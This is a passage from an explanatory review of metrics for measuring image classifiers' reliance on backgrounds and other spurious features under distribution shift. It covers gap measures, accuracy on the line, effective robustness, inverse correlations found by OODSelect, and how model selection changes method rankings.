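DPN-92 comes first, second or last depending on the score. Like model A in the invented example at the start, it is more accurate than ResNet-50 but has a larger gap. It falls behind MobileNet-v3 in the last two rows because it makes few errors to begin with, so a small rise in points is a large relative increase. Its error rate rises from 14.6% to 22.4%, an increase of about 53%. MobileNet-v3's rises by more points, from 30.3% to 43.9%, but the relative increase is smaller, at about 45%.

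With 4,050 test images, some of these differences could be due to chance, including DPN-92's lead over ResNet-50 in accuracy and MobileNet's lead over DPN-92 in the last two rows. But the choice of score still matters a lot. MobileNet seems to rely on backgrounds almost twice as much as DPN-92 when measured by the absolute gap, but about equally when measured by the increase in errors.

The first row is the relevant one for choosing a model to use on pictures with unpredictable backgrounds. The share of accuracy lost is a reasonable measure of reliance if a misleading background causes errors on a fixed proportion of the pictures a model would otherwise get right. The relative increase in error rate is harder to defend. A rise from 1% errors to 3% triples the error rate, while a rise from 40% to 60% increases it by only half.

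Worst-group accuracy requires separate results for each combination of object and background, which Xiao and colleagues do not report. Ranking by this score can also change the order of models. In the study by Sarridis and colleagues, a SigLIP 2 model had higher ImageNet accuracy than an older SigLIP model (85.0% against 83.1%) but lower worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars (73.6% against 86.4%). Because the score depends only on the weakest of the eight groups, a model can improve on the other seven and still drop in the ranking.

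The choice of score may also help explain a contradiction about adversarial training. In tests with noise and pasted backgrounds, it mostly seemed to increase reliance on spurious features. In their spuriosity rankings of 89 models, however, Wang and colleagues found that adversarially trained models had the least bias and CLIP models the most. Their score is an absolute gap in accuracy, and adversarially trained models may have less accuracy to lose. Dividing each gap by the model's accuracy on the pictures with the spurious feature would test this explanation. The images may also contribute to the contradiction, because Wang and colleagues used natural photographs instead of edited ones.

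### Accuracy on the line and effective robustness

One way to allow for differences in ordinary accuracy is to estimate how well a model of a given accuracy usually does after the shift. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar test data against its accuracy on shifted data. On many datasets the points lay close to a rising straight line. R², the share of variation the line explains, was 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models tested on the newer ImageNet test set, and 0.984 for 162 models that classified satellite images from later years.

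The line is straight only after a probit transform, which converts each accuracy into a position on the normal curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The logit scale used for ObjectNet has a similar effect.

On small photographs from the CIFAR-10 classes, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. Even nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a picture based on the training pictures most similar to it, followed the same trend as neural networks.

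The pattern has exceptions. For wildlife cameras at new locations, R² was 0.881 for models pretrained on ImageNet but 0.536 for models trained from scratch. On Camelyon17, which tests tumour detection in tissue images from a new hospital, models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% on the new one.

Effective robustness, the measure that Taori and colleagues used for adversarially trained models on ObjectNet, is a model's distance from the line:

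effective robustness = accuracy after the shift − accuracy predicted by the trend.

ImageNet-9 can serve as a worked example. The five networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on IN-9L lie almost exactly on a line (R² = 0.996). If z stands for the probit transform, the line is

z(Mixed-Rand) = 1.076 · z(Mixed-Same) − 0.669.

The ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 82.3% on Mixed-Same, and z(82.3%) is 0.927. The line predicts 1.076 × 0.927 − 0.669 = 0.328 for Mixed-Rand, which converts back to 62.9%. The network scored 76.3%, so its effective robustness is 13.4 points. The same calculation gives 10.6 points for MobileNet-v3 and 9.7 for DPN-92.

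High effective robustness doesn't always mean that a model is much better after the shift. The ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L has an effective robustness of about zero, but does almost as well on Mixed-Rand as the ImageNet version, which has 13.4 points. The ImageNet version's higher effective robustness and smaller background gap come mostly from doing worse on Mixed-Same.

The result also depends on which pictures are used to measure accuracy before the shift. With the original photographs instead of Mixed-Same, effective robustness is 2.8 points for ResNet-50, 2.1 for DPN-92 and −5.0 for MobileNet-v3, which drops from second place to third. MobileNet-v3 lost 21.3 points between the original photographs and Mixed-Same, so this version of the score penalizes it for handling pasted pictures badly. The line is fitted to five models, so it is only an illustration. Miller and colleagues used hundreds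 of models for most of their trends.

### Where higher accuracy goes with worse results

A model that relies on a background should gain accuracy where the background matches and lose it where the background misleads. So why do the two accuracies usually rise together? Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that part of the answer is how researchers choose their models. (ID means in-distribution, or familiar data, and OOD means out-of-distribution, or shifted data.)

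Their main experiment used Camelyon17 and ten versions of one convolutional network, pretrained with different random seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each version, once for each combination of ten new seeds and ten training lengths, which gave 1,000 ERM models. They also trained groups of 24 last layers together, penalizing any two layers in a group that responded to the same features in the same way. This produced about 24,000 more models with a much wider range of accuracies.

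Among models that shared the same pretrained network, higher accuracy on familiar hospitals often went with lower accuracy on the new one. This pattern was faint among the ERM models because their accuracies on familiar hospitals were so similar. It was obvious in the wider set, where both accuracies rose up to a point, after which further gains on familiar hospitals came with lower accuracy on the new one.

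The researchers then kept only the ERM models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together. The inverse relation disappeared. As in an earlier large study, the points formed a vertical line, with similar accuracy on familiar data and widely varying accuracy on data from the new hospital. Comparing finished models from different networks can therefore miss a trade-off that exists within each network.

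They found inverse relations to varying degrees on four of five further datasets, including Waterbirds, this time without the special penalty. The result is less surprising on Waterbirds, because researchers built the correlation into that dataset and retraining the last layer there also raised worst-group accuracy but lowered average accuracy.

### What pooling the test pictures can hide

Overall accuracy can rise from one model to the next while accuracy on some pictures falls. Suppose 80 of 100 test pictures have familiar backgrounds and 20 have misleading ones. One model classifies 70% of the familiar group and 60% of the misleading group correctly, for an overall accuracy of 68%. Another gets 90% and 40%, for an overall accuracy of 80%. The second model scores 12 points higher overall but 20 points lower on the pictures with misleading backgrounds.

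Salaudeen and colleagues looked for such pictures with a method called OODSelect:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data. Record each model's accuracy on familiar test data and whether it classifies each shifted example correctly.
2. Choose a subset size and search for the examples on which accuracy has the most negative correlation with familiar accuracy. Trying every subset would take too long, so the program gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually, with a penalty if they don't add up to the chosen size.
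3. Measure the correlation again on models that played no part in the search.

The table shows the largest subset they list for each dataset with a correlation of about −0.3, their threshold for an inverse relation.

| Dataset | Task | Shifted examples | Subset with inverse relation | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Any finding or none, new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) | 1,800 |
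| CivilComments | Toxic or non-toxic text | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) | 710 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | Tumour or normal tissue | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) | 944 |
| VLCS | Five kinds of object, new photo collection | 2,656 | 800 (30%) | 4,200 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | Tumour or normal tissue | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) | 944 |
| Terra Incognita | Wildlife at a new camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) | 2,980 |
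| PACS | Seven kinds of object, in sketches | 3,929 | 250 (6%) | 2,804 |

The correlation can change sign between a full set of pictures and a subset of it. For the chest X-rays, it was 0.86 on the full set and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000. For Terra Incognita, the wildlife pictures collected by Beery and colleagues, it fell from 0.89 on the full set to −0.77 on a subset of about 1,000. That subset included infrared pictures and partly hidden bobcats. The excluded pictures, which showed centred bobcats in daylight, looked more like the training data.

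Several checks suggest that these subsets aren't flukes. Randomly chosen subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the pictures that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero. The inverse relation also remained, though weaker, when the subsets were found with some families of network and tested on others.

But the search doesn't show why better models do worse on these examples. Wrong labels could have the same effect. In a two-class task, a model that is right about a mislabelled picture gets marked wrong, so measured accuracy on such pictures falls as models improve. The check with the most misclassified pictures doesn't fully rule this out, because they may be a mixture of mislabelled and difficult ones. Wrong labels alone seem unlikely to account for 77% of the X-rays, but differences in how hospitals label borderline cases could contribute.

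A correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy differs between models. With the same correlation of −0.60, accuracy on the X-ray subset could fall by ten points from the weakest model to the best, or by one. If one model is 2 points better than another on all the X-rays but 1 point worse on the 77% in the subset, it must be about 12 points better on the remaining 23%. Whether that model is preferable depends on which patients are in each part. Patients in an "other pleural" category were somewhat more common in the subset than in the full set (68% against 61%), and the mix of patients also differed by sex and race.

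The preprint calls the usual positive trend "often an artifact" of pooling, while the conference version by Salaudeen and colleagues says only that it "can be". The weaker wording fits the evidence better, since PACS yielded only a small subset. The inverse relation also disappeared for zero-shot vision-language models, whose correlations on the selected examples ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against taking this as proof of robustness, because these models were not trained specifically on the "familiar" data, or may have seen both sets.

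### Two explanations of a rising trend

Researchers disagree about what accuracy on the line means for spurious correlations. Optimists think the remedy is better general models, since improving accuracy on familiar data also improves accuracy after a shift. Miller and colleagues support this view for the datasets they studied, but leave open whether improving general models is the only or best way to make them robust.

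The opposing view is that a strong rising trend indicates a bad benchmark. According to *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, a test that reveals reliance on spurious features should not show accuracy on the line, but most leading datasets do. One condition for a suitable test, according to an earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, is that the spurious correlation reverses in the test data or becomes weak enough compared with the noise. Salaudeen led both papers and the work on OODSelect, so the three do not independently support one another.

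Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. If a second hospital's X-rays also show tubes in treated patients, the model will do well there too and look robust, even though it could miss the condition in patients who have not been treated yet.

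Both views can be partly right, as a simple model shows. Let r be a classifier's ability to recognize objects and s the accuracy it gains from matching backgrounds. Suppose its accuracy is r + s on ordinary pictures and r − s when backgrounds point to the wrong class. Across many classifiers, the covariance of the two accuracies, which is positive if they rise together, is

Cov(r + s, r − s) = Var(r) − Var(s).

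The trend rises if classifiers differ more in how well they recognize objects than in how much they use backgrounds, and falls if the reverse is true. Miller and colleagues compared very different models, some trained on 1% of the data and others on 80%, so recognition varied widely. Teney and colleagues kept the features fixed and retrained only the last layer, which probably left much less variation in recognition. Their opposite results may therefore be due as much to the choice of models as to the data.

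If the backgrounds are random instead of reversed, accuracy after the shift is about r. The covariance is then Var(r) + Cov(r, s), which is positive unless classifiers with better recognition rely much less on backgrounds. This fits ImageNet-9, where the five networks form a nearly perfect rising line although random backgrounds carry no information about the class. So a rising trend doesn't prove that a benchmark has left the correlation intact or that relying on the background is harmless.

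To decide between the two views on a given benchmark, researchers should first check whether the spurious feature still predicts the label in the test set. They could train a classifier on backgrounds alone and test it on the shifted pictures. If it still does well, the correlation still holds, and the trend is weak evidence about the harm from relying on it. *OoD Bench* (Ye, 2022) draws a related distinction between correlation shift, such as digits whose colours match their labels in training and conflict with them in testing, and diversity shift, where the test set contains new kinds of picture. A new camera location may mostly cause diversity shift.

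If the background no longer predicts the label, the next step is to compare models that recognize objects equally well on plain backgrounds but rely on the background to different degrees. If better general models kept improving on the mismatched pictures until the gap closed, that would support the optimistic view that general improvement is enough. If their accuracy on those pictures stalled or fell while models that rely less on the background did better, general improvement would not be enough. The evidence from UrbanCars, which deliberately includes misleading backgrounds and objects, is mixed so far, because worst-group accuracy rises only weakly with ImageNet accuracy.

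### How model selection changes the winner

A ranking of training methods also depends on how researchers choose each method's settings and stopping point. On Waterbirds, Teney and colleagues found that the epoch with the highest accuracy on familiar data was often not the one with the highest accuracy on shifted data. This trade-off appeared both within single training runs and between methods. Selecting models by ordinary validation accuracy may therefore discard the most robust ones before the methods are compared.

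*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method is incomplete without a rule for selecting models. It tests nine methods on seven datasets with three selection rules, and finds that carefully tuned ERM matches the best results. Inconsistent experiments probably accounted for part of the apparent advantage of newer methods.

Group labels in the validation set can help some methods more than others. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models without them, ERM fell a further 5.2 points behind group subsampling on average over four datasets. That exceeds the 3.6-point gap between the two methods on Waterbirds when both had group labels for tuning. In the SubpopBench runs on NICO++ without group labels in training, DFR overtook ERM when the validation set had no group labels either.
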